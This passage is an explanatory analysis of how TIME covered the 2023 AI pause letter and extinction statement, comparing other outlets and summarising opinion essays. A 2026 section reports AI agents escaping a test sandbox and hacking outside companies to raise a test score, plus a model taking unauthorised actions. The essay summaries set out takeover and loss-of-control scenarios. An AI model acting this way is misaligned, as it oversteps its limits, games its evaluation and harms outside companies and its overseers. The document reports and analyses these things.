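# How TIME covered the 2023 AI pause letter and the AI extinction statement

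## What were the pause letter and the extinction statement?

The pause letter and the extinction statement were two public appeals about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), published in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter in March. The letter asked AI labs to hold off for at least six months on training anything stronger than GPT-4, then the leading model. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works on severe risks from AI, published the extinction statement on 30 May. Its single sentence ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME magazine covered both appeals in news articles, in opinion essays and on a cover.

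Researchers had been arguing about AI risk for years before either document appeared. Some worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Their scenarios usually involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at all of them. Others worry most about harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation, the exploitation of workers, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Many people worry about both. But a news story has one headline and room for only a few voices, so a reporter has to decide what the issue is about. Media scholars use the term framing for this choice of headline, facts, sources and wording. The two documents gave reporters rather different material to frame.

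### The pause letter

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated eight days later, 22 March, but did not reach the press until 28 and 29 March. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), a page of answers to reporters and critics, says that the letter was under embargo and that somebody shared it on social media too early, which helps to explain the confusion over dates. So Mathews (2023) was right to date publication to 29 March in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, and other journalists were also right to give the date on the letter.

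FLI wanted every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training builds a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips for weeks or months. The letter describes the pause as a step back from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models. FLI did not ask anyone to withdraw a product or to stop AI research in general. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to cover every key actor. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

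The labs and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. FLI wrote that systems following the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. It also wrote that labs should develop powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grows. FLI responded in the letter, "We agree. That point is now."

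Besides the pause, FLI wanted governments to set up regulators dedicated to AI, track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and introduce watermarks to help tell real material from synthetic. It also asked for auditing and certification, legal liability for harm that AI causes, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption it expected. FLI acknowledged in its FAQs that none of this could be completed in six months.

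The letter also gives no way to measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4." FLI wrote on its FAQ page that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not specify the threshold.

FLI presented the risks as four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart and replace them? Should they risk losing control of civilization? The first two concern things that were already happening in 2023 or looked close. The last two concern existential risk, though the letter does not use the word "extinction". The reference list also covers both kinds of risk. It includes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*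 and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others, several of whom soon criticised the letter.

This breadth let people sign for different reasons. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was concerned about existential risk, while the psychologist Gary Marcus was concerned about things like AI propaganda. Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, signed even though he said a six-month pause was probably not the best idea. FLI acknowledged in the FAQs that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter. Reporters therefore could not assume that everyone who signed supported the pause or predicted doom.

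FLI's president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded FLI in 2014 with four others, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to the FAQs, FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. The other signatories first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign.

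Musk's name led much of the coverage. He had given FLI $10 million to start its research programme in 2015. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, from 31 March 2023, at first described the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary donor, which Reuters then corrected to "a major donor". The difference is substantial, since FLI's endowment in 2021 was about $666 million, far more than Musk's opening gift. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and found it "quite hilarious" that people suspected Musk of trying to slow down a competitor. The suspicion arose because Musk had co-founded OpenAI and, as Mathews noted, had been its biggest initial donor. Tegmark's denial matches the FAQs' account of the drafting, but both come from FLI. The record shows that Musk was a funder and a signatory, but not that he helped write the letter.

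### The extinction statement

The CAIS statement is much shorter than the pause letter. Its signatories endorsed only one 22-word sentence. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and they put that risk in the same group as pandemics, nuclear war and other "societal-scale risks".

The *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a single sentence below a short preamble. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In it, CAIS wrote that experts, journalists and policymakers were increasingly discussing a broad range of urgent risks from AI, but that it could still be hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. CAIS wanted to open up that discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts shared the concern.

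The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge. CAIS credits him with proposing a single sentence instead of a longer letter, to draw broader consensus. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the statement. It was meant to change a climate in which, he said, extinction from AI had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and researchers feared for their careers if they brought it up. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), a New York Times report, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, calling the statement a "coming-out" for industry figures who had voiced such worries only in private.

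The statement proposes no policy for the same reason. People who agree that a danger is serious may disagree about what to do, and each proposed remedy gives someone a reason not to sign. According to Courthouse News, Hendrycks said CAIS kept the text to one sentence to include scientists who might disagree about the most likely risks or the best solutions. He told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), a newsletter from Fortune magazine, quoted him as saying that with longer texts "people might object to small details" and reported his hope that the statement would inspire more thought about policy.

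CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI who had left Google at the start of May to speak more freely. According to Roose, it then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed it.

The extinction statement committed its signatories to less than many headlines suggested. The sentence they signed is about priorities. It gives no probability that AI will cause extinction, no date and no account of how it would happen, so someone who thought the chance was one in a hundred could sign it as comfortably as someone who thought it was one in two. The Center for AI Safety itself went further in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". That is a claim about the size of the danger, which is stronger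 than what people had signed.

The press release also went beyond the statement by addressing present harms. In it, Hendrycks spoke of immediate risks such as malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment, and CAIS wrote that it was crucial to address harms that people around the world were already feeling. A journalist who had only the one-sentence statement could not quote CAIS on these harms.

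Some signatories of the extinction statement supported specific policies, although the statement itself proposed none. Earlier in May, as Roose reported, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate subcommittee that the risks warranted government intervention. He had also supported government licences for makers of the most advanced models and, with two colleagues, proposed an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

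### Who signed

Signature counts for the pause letter vary widely between articles, mostly because the articles appeared on different days. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 names on 29 March, Mathews more than 1,200 the next morning, and Reuters more than 1,800 by 31 March. The counter on FLI's website had reached 31,810 by August 2026, but anyone can still add a name there, so the total is a poor measure of how many experts supported the letter.

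| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Early total | More than 1,100 on 29 March 2023 ; more than 1,800 on 31 March 2023 | More than 350 on 30 May 2023 |
| Later total | 31,810 by August 2026 | CAIS lists the names without a total |
| AI academics | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song |
| Lab chief executives | Emad Mostaque (Stability AI), Connor Leahy (Conjecture) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) |
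| Notable absentees | Altman, Hassabis, Hinton | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yann LeCun and the leaders of Meta, as of 30 May 2023 |

FLI's FAQs, dated 31 March 2023, list over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories. Reuters counted about 1,800 signatories of every kind that day. FLI kept updating the page, so its numbers almost certainly describe a later date and are not reliable for the launch.

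The pause letter's early list of signatories also included false names. FLI wrote that after the embargo broke, some people were "incorrectly and maliciously added" before it was ready to publish widely. FLI then tightened its process and vouched for the names at the top of the list. Two months later, CAIS confirmed each signatory of the extinction statement by email or personal contact.

The biggest difference is in the row for chief executives. Roose observed that the pause letter did not have many signatures from the leading labs, which would have had to do the pausing. Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarked drily that a 22-word statement hardly has more nuance, but that it does get rid of the pause. Signing the statement committed Altman to an opinion about priorities, whereas signing the letter would have committed him to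 stopping something. His signature is therefore good evidence that he was willing to call the risk serious in public, but poor evidence about what he would do.

Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. LeCun had not signed the statement when it came out. Meyer wrote that "no one from Meta" had signed. CAIS was more careful in its own release and said only that Meta's leaders had not signed. By October 2024, the list included a research scientist at Meta AI.

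The two lists of signatories do not represent rival camps. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Mostaque signed both the letter and the statement. Bill Gates declined to sign the letter but signed the statement. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, objected in March to FLI's use of her research but also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

TIME began in 1923 as an American weekly magazine for general readers. It publishes news reports separately from its Ideas section, which carries signed opinion essays, mostly by outside writers. These essays express their authors' views, while news reports should be accurate and fair in what they include.

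## How did TIME's news reports present the two documents?

TIME ran one news report on each document. Both reports are well under a thousand words and mostly accurate. Their weaknesses are mainly omissions, plus a few phrases that overstated what the documents said.

### The report of 29 March 2023

TIME's account of the pause letter is Billy Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023). The article has carried two headlines, the current one about Musk and another about the AI labs that did not mention him. The page's web address also contains Musk's name. Publishers usually set the address when they post a story, so the emphasis on Musk probably dates from the first day and not from November 2025, when TIME last updated the page. However, Perrigo mentioned Musk only twice, in passing, and did not quote him or explain why he wanted a pause.

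TIME published the story at 04:01 UTC, one minute past midnight in New York. FLI had sent out the letter under embargo, and the timing suggests that Perrigo had the text in advance and held the story until the embargo lifted. That would also explain why the article describes the signatures "as of Tuesday", the day before. Under an embargo it is easier to interview signatories than people who have never seen the letter, which may partly explain why the article includes no opponents. The embargo cannot be the whole reason, because the letter had already leaked and TIME could have added reactions later.

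Besides Musk, Perrigo named the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Mostaque of Stability AI, and Tristan Harris, who runs the Center for Humane Technology. He described the scientists only collectively, as "some of AI's most distinguished academics". This is an odd choice, because Bengio and Russell come first in FLI's list of prominent signatories, above Musk, and their names are the best answer to any suspicion that the letter was a Musk project.

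Perrigo was more careful about whether the signatures were real. Perrigo wrote that no OpenAI employee had signed by Tuesday, although Sam Altman's name "briefly appeared then disappeared" from the list, and warned that "TIME was not able to verify that all signatures were genuine." There was good reason for the warning. According to Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, a piece for the news site Pirate Wires, Anthony Aguirre of FLI said that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake and that FLI had removed them. Altman's name then came back after the embargo lifted, and the rapper Ja Rule also seemed to have signed.

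Perrigo did not explain why Altman's name had vanished, so a reader could easily have assumed that Altman had signed and then changed his mind. The same day, Narayan, Hu and colleagues at Reuters reported in *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* that an FLI spokesperson had told them Altman had not signed. Hu also confirmed that Musk and Mostaque had signed, as Gorrell noted, so TIME's headline was accurate.

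Both of the article's interviewees had signed the letter. Gary Marcus told TIME that there were "serious near-term and far-term risks" and that companies seemed to have lost interest in responsibility just when people needed it most. Simeon Campos, the head of the AI safety start-up SaferAI, made the article's clearest argument for a pause. He argued that nobody can manage the risks of a system when its own inventors do not know how it works, what it can do or how to limit its behaviour. Neither man expressed any doubt about the letter in the article, but Marcus had some. He told Narayan and colleagues, "The letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right."

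Most of the article's claims about danger are quotations, but two sentences near the top are in TIME's own voice. Perrigo wrote that GPT-4 had led researchers to "slash their expectations" for when AGI will arrive, and that many experts fear "humanity is sleepwalking into catastrophe" as an AI arms race heats up. He cited no researcher, survey or forecast in support of either claim. Neither claim is absurd, and the letter cites a paper whose title refers to "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. But GPT-4 had been public for only two weeks, and the unqualified word "researchers" suggests that researchers in general had changed their minds. Perrigo also took for granted that AGI will arrive. The Future of Life Institute was more guarded in FAQs it posted two days later, calling AGI "a polarizing issue even for scientists who work on AI every day" and acknowledging that it might be wrong.

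Perrigo makes a similar slip in the opening paragraph. The Future of Life Institute had written that "human-competitive" AI "can pose" profound risks to humanity and society. Perrigo wrote that recent advances in AI "present" those risks, which states a possibility as a fact. The difference is small, because FLI went on to argue that current systems were becoming human-competitive.

### What Perrigo left out

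Perrigo described the pause as one on "new super-powerful systems". This omits the GPT-4 threshold, the letter's only criterion for whether a lab has to stop. Without it, readers could not see how few companies the pause would affect, or how vague the threshold was. Perrigo also wrote "for six months", but FLI had asked for at least six.

The article also leaves out the second stage of FLI's plan, a compulsory government moratorium, so TIME's readers saw only a voluntary appeal to companies. Perrigo includes the shared safety protocols and outside audits but omits the new regulators, legal liability and tracking of large pools of computing power, which made up most of what FLI wanted from governments.

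Perrigo mentioned FLI once, as the organisation whose website "hosted" the letter, and did not explain what FLI is or who pays for it. This is the most serious gap, because the headline was about Musk, who had funded FLI. Narayan and colleagues reported this funding the same day, citing the European Union's transparency register, and named two other funders, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. They overstated the Musk Foundation's share, but their readers could still take the funding into account. Perrigo also left out that Musk had co-founded OpenAI and fallen out with it.

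Perrigo did not mention that FLI had cited his own January 2023 TIME article about Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to support the claim that top AI labs acknowledge the risks. The citation is hardly a conflict of interest, and Tegmark told Reuters that when FLI cites people it does not mean they endorse the letter. Still, TIME could easily have disclosed it in one line.

Nobody in the article disagrees with the letter. FLI was asking companies such as OpenAI and Google to stop some of their most important work, but Perrigo included no response from any lab and did not mention asking for one.

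### How Fortune and others covered the letter that day

Fortune posted its report at 6:34 a.m. in New York, about six and a half hours after TIME's. In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, Kahn (2023) covered the GPT-4 threshold, the government moratorium and most of the policy list, and noted that FLI had not defined a model's "power" or explained how anyone would verify a pause. Kahn also reported that Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented.

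Kahn's report also quotes three opponents: Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning who called the moratorium "a terrible idea"; Emily Bender; and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Fortune added all three in an update later that day, along with a noncommittal comment from Anthropic, as Kahn acknowledged at the foot of the story, so its first version, like TIME's report, quoted no opponents.

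Fortune went back to its story after people had reacted. This took little effort, since Ng, Bender and Narayanan had all posted their objections on Twitter. TIME has updated its page at least once in the more than three years since, but the page still includes no critics.

Like TIME, Semafor quoted no opponent in its short report, *Elon Musk signs open letter calling for a pause on AI training* (Capelouto, 2023), though it mentioned Mostaque's reservations about the letter and described Musk's feud with Altman. Narayan and colleagues did quote a critic, Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, who wanted more transparency from researchers and saw no need to "pull the handbrake".

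| | TIME (Perrigo) | Fortune (Kahn) | Reuters (Narayan and colleagues) | Semafor (Capelouto) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 threshold | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government moratorium | No | Yes | No | No |
| FLI's funders | No | No | Yes | No |
| Musk's past with OpenAI | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opponents quoted | None | Three, added later that day | One | None |
| Caution about signatures | Warned that some might not be genuine | None | Reported that Altman had not signed | Wrote of "apparent signatories" |

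TIME's omission of the threshold is the hardest to excuse, since the other three reports all included it, even Semafor's, which is shorter than TIME's. TIME also left out the moratorium, but that was easier to miss, and only Fortune reported it. TIME's report gave the clearest warning of the four about the signatures.

### The report of 30 May 2023

TIME's *AI Is as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War, Top CEOs Say* is a better report than the one from March, despite its headline. TIME printed the extinction statement in full in the second paragraph and identified the Center for AI Safety as a California nonprofit. It also quoted from the preamble to explain the statement's purpose.

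TIME called the statement the chief executives' "most unified" yet on existential risk, and most of the article is about who signed it. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei ran the three labs that TIME said were widely seen as the most advanced. TIME also named Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and James Manyika, a vice president at Google, and noted that Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor and that Google owned DeepMind. This time it named scientists too, among them Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The March letter, by contrast, had "lacked sign-on from the most powerful people at the top of AI companies".

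TIME was right to notice this, because the people who could slow AI development had now signed a warning about it. But TIME did not ask what they would do about it.

TIME's other criticism of the pause letter was that FLI had proposed a solution "that many said was implausible". Further down, TIME added that progressives in the AI community had objected that talk of an apocalypse distracted from present harms. The March report had mentioned neither objection. TIME's news pages first reported them two months later, in an article about something else, and did not name anyone who had made them. TIME also misdescribed the letter as a call for "a six-month pause on AI development". FLI had expressly denied wanting that, and Perrigo had reported the denial in March.

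The article has no interviews and quotes only the statement, its preamble and the Twitter posts of Hendrycks, who said that CAIS cared about present harms too. None of the chief executives in the headline explained why they had signed. In March, Perrigo had at least asked two signatories that question.

TIME put the statement in its political context. It reported that the G7, a group of large rich democracies, was about to hold its first meeting on technical standards for AI, and that European lawmakers were examining the EU's AI Act. It also noted that Altman had called for global regulation while pushing back against the EU's version. This is the nearest the article comes to doubting a signatory's motives. DW went further the same day, noting that Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's plans before partly backing down.

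In the last paragraph, TIME found it notable that no Meta employees had signed, given that the company's AI division was close to the front of the field and had built a model that could beat human experts at the strategy game Diplomacy. The Center for AI Safety had said only that none of Meta's leaders had signed. TIME added that LeCun had "rubbished" the idea that AI poses an existential risk. LeCun is the only person in either report who rejects that idea outright, and TIME did not quote him.

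### "As risky as pandemics and nuclear war"

According to TIME's headline, the chief executives said that AI is as risky as pandemics and nuclear war, but the sentence they signed is only about priorities. The priority a risk deserves depends on both its size and how much good extra effort would do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a signatory puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% and the chance of a nuclear war at 5%. Suppose also that a given amount of work would halve the AI risk but cut the nuclear risk by only a tenth, perhaps because governments have already spent decades on it. The work would remove half a percentage point of risk in either case, so this person could rank the two as equal priorities and sign the statement while believing that nuclear war is five times as likely. The headline could also be wrong in the other direction. Few pandemics threaten to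 wipe out humanity, so a signatory might well think that AI is a much worse danger than a pandemic.

The statement's phrase "other societal-scale risks" does put AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, and TIME's "as risky as" goes only slightly further. Many others made the same comparison, including the Center for AI Safety in the headline of its own press release, so TIME hardly distorted the organisers' message. Bove (2023) in Fortune described threats to humanity's survival "on par with" nuclear warfare and pandemics, and Roose used nearly the same phrase in the New York Times.

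SiliconANGLE's *Coalition of AI leaders sees 'societal-scale risks' from the technology's misuse* (2023) paraphrased the statement more accurately, saying that the signatories wanted AI's potential problems to get "the same urgency" as pandemics and nuclear war. This compares how the world should respond to the dangers, not how large they are. Hendrycks made the same comparison in the body of the press release, where he asked for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into nuclear risks.

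TIME's full headline ends with the words "Urging Global Cooperation", which have even less support. The signed sentence contains the word "global" but doesn't mention cooperation. Hendrycks called for "global action" in the press release, but the chief executives had not signed it. Readers could compare the headline with the sentence in the second paragraph, but anyone who saw only the headline would have attributed to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei a claim they had not made.

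### Two claims and what happened later

TIME reported in May 2023 that many people thought a pause implausible, and no lab adopted the one FLI wanted that year. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing the company's own schedule. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian that he had not expected it to stop companies from working on models more powerful than GPT-4. He said many executives privately wanted a pause but were racing one another, and that "no company can pause alone".

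In 2026 two companies paused some of their AI training. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the pause had lasted two weeks and covered only some aspects of training. At that point OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, while smaller training runs continued. Anthropic then revealed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several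 weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it did so after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

These pauses count against the strongest form of the objection, which is that no company in a race can risk stopping. But FLI had proposed a verifiable pause of at least six months that covered every key actor. These pauses lasted only weeks, each company decided for itself what to stop, and both were reacting to misbehaviour by AI models rather than to a public appeal. The joint pause that people called implausible in 2023 is therefore still untested. Fortune (2026) reported that experts in July 2026 still doubted that any single company could credibly slow down by itself, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

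TIME also predicted that the EU's AI Act was unlikely to come fully into force until at least 2025. DW gave 2026 as the expected date. TIME's prediction was correct but cautious, because it set only an earliest date. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect on 2 February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose AI models followed on 2 August 2025. The law as adopted set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application, with an extension to 2 August 2027 for some high-risk systems in products that the EU already regulates. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems further. As of December 2026, the Act still does not apply in full.

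## What did TIME's opinion essays and cover add?

TIME's news reports said that prominent people feared AI but barely explained why. Four essays in its Ideas section, published between 29 March and 31 May 2023, gave the explanations. All four authors thought advanced AI might wipe out humanity, but they gave different reasons and wanted different responses.

### The February cover

TIME had put AI on its cover a month before the pause letter. In *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything*, Chow and Perrigo (2023) wrote that the public had taken up ChatGPT faster than Instagram or TikTok. In the subheading, TIME asked whether tech companies were "making the same old mistakes", a reference to the mistakes of social media and cryptocurrency. In a newsletter about the story, Chow and Perrigo told readers to be "concerned at least as much as you're excited".

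The cover showed a screenshot in which the two reporters asked ChatGPT what it thought of their headline. According to 80 Level's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Featured on TIME Magazine's Cover*, ChatGPT called the headline "thought-provoking" but added that some might find it "sensational or alarmist", a complaint TIME also received from people in June.

### Yudkowsky's call to shut it all down

About 18 hours after its news report on the pause letter, TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been warning about superhuman AI for some twenty years. He respected the letter's signers and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

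Yudkowsky's argument is about AI that is smarter than people, whereas the letter was about "human-competitive" AI. He wrote that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI care about people, so by default it would not, but it would still have uses for the atoms they are made of. He argued that it would win any conflict because it would think far faster and better than its opponents. It could also get out of its computers, for instance by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. People could not learn from the first serious failure, as engineers normally do, because it would kill everyone. He concluded that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

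Yudkowsky's argument depends on the AI winning, and he supported this largely with comparisons, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. When Otto Barten and Joep Meindertsma, two campaigners for a pause, made a similar chess comparison in TIME that July, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk, objected that the smarter side does not always win. The reader said they could easily beat Stockfish if it started without its queen, and that people would control the power stations, factories and weapons at the start of a conflict with AI. Another reader answered that an AI would also start with big advantages, because it would have taken in most of the world's information and could act much faster than people. Chess players can settle such questions from thousands of past games,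 but there have been no wars between people and superhuman machines to learn from. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is therefore much harder to defend than the claim that the danger is serious.

His claim that "there is no plan" has held up better. He complained in 2023 that OpenAI intended to have a future AI work out alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. More than three years later, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a lab employee saying there was still no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

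Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for their own militaries. He wanted them to shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips that train AI, and track every GPU sold. He also wanted them to cap the computing power anyone may use for training and lower the cap as algorithms improve. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

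How reasonable a strike on a data centre sounds depends on how far a reader accepts the forecast. Someone nearly sure that the data centre will kill everyone should accept a strike with a 5% risk of nuclear war, but someone who puts the danger from the data centre at 1% would consider the same strike reckless.

The airstrikes got most of the attention. Mike Solana of Pirate Wires mocked the idea in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*. In *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Vice claimed that Yudkowsky wanted to "threaten to nuke" countries that would not stop, which he had not written. On 31 March, Yudkowsky clarified that he meant conventional strikes, which governments should carry out even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. Vice's headline is closer to the essay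 than the article's text is, because Yudkowsky did want diplomats to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

He conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them and that striking one that had not signed would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

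Within a day, the essay came up at the White House press briefing on 30 March. Peter Doocy of Fox News read the line about everyone on Earth dying and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The White House transcript records laughter. Jean-Pierre said several times that the administration had a "comprehensive process" for AI, and thanked Doocy for the drama. Doocy did not name Yudkowsky or TIME, but Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the essay as his source. He also asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had written that none of the danger depended on consciousness.

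### Tegmark's asteroid

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published on 25 April, Max Tegmark (2023) asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. People would rush to deflect it, he argued. He wrote that half of AI researchers say the same about AI, yet the world responds like the politicians in the film satire *Don't Look Up*, who ignore the scientists. He then restated thirteen common responses to AI risk as remarks about the asteroid and answered each one. *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the essay more palatable than Yudkowsky's and a good piece to send to newcomers.

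Tegmark's case rests on what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. If intelligence is information processing, computers can have it just as brains can. An AI as capable as people could do AI research and design a better AI, which could then design an even better one. Nearly any open-ended goal would give the resulting superintelligence a reason to protect itself and gather resources. Humanity might then die out as a side effect, much as people wiped out the West African black rhino without hating rhinos.

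Tegmark relies heavily on comparing AI to an asteroid, which is a poor match in one respect. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from its orbit, whereas Tegmark's 10% came from asking researchers for their opinions about machines nobody had built. He said that objecting to extinction talk because it distracts from present harms is like refusing to discuss an inbound asteroid because of climate change. That argument works only for readers who already accept that an extinction threat is approaching. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) replied more bluntly that being able to imagine a disaster does not mean it will happen.

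Tegmark looks better on timing. He argued against the view that AGI was decades away, and in September 2026 OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly talking about its arrival, Axios reported.

Tegmark criticised Altman and Hassabis for not agreeing to "the recently proposed 6-month pause", but did not mention that FLI, which he leads, had proposed it. TIME's page for the essay has no note about the author either. Readers who did not know who Tegmark was would have thought he was commenting on the proposal as an outsider.

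### Hendrycks on natural selection

On 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, TIME published *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), an essay by Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), had released the statement. TIME identified him as CAIS's director, but he credited the statement to "a broad coalition of AI experts", and neither he nor TIME explained that CAIS had organised it. The heads of the organisations behind the letter and the statement therefore wrote two of the four essays, and neither essay made the connection clear.

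Hendrycks described how people might lose control without a sudden takeover. In his scenario, a chief executive gives an AI assistant small jobs, then bigger ones, and checks its work less as months pass without a mistake. Competitors that supervise their AI more closely fall behind, so every company loosens its supervision, until AI systems run the economy.

Hendrycks called this natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and succeed at different rates because of them. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet these conditions and can change much faster than animals. He expected competition to favour systems that behave selfishly and are hard to control or switch off. He wanted early regulation and government money for safety research, which he thought should advance as quickly as research on making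 AI more capable, but he did not ask for a pause.

*The Selfish Machine*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that selection acts on AI but rejects the inference that this makes AI selfish. That inference is the weak step, because the result of selection depends on what gets selected. Farmers have bred cattle for docility, and customers may likewise prefer AI systems that follow instructions. Hendrycks also used "selfish" so broadly that it covered any AI that automated a task and left somebody jobless. By that standard, a cash machine that replaces a bank clerk is selfish too.

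The economist Tyler Cowen had raised another problem in April, in response to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the paper where Hendrycks first made the argument. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen asked for a formal model of the kind that biologists and economists use, and could not see why Hendrycks drew such extreme conclusions without one. The TIME essay, published in May, has no formal model either. Cowen also reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, a figure that is not in the TIME essay.

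### Grace's thin ice

Hendrycks assumed that competition pushes everyone to hurry. The same day, TIME published *AI Is Not an Arms Race* by Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. Grace thought hurrying might be a mistake even for a purely selfish competitor because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner may be the AI itself rather than the side that gets ahead.

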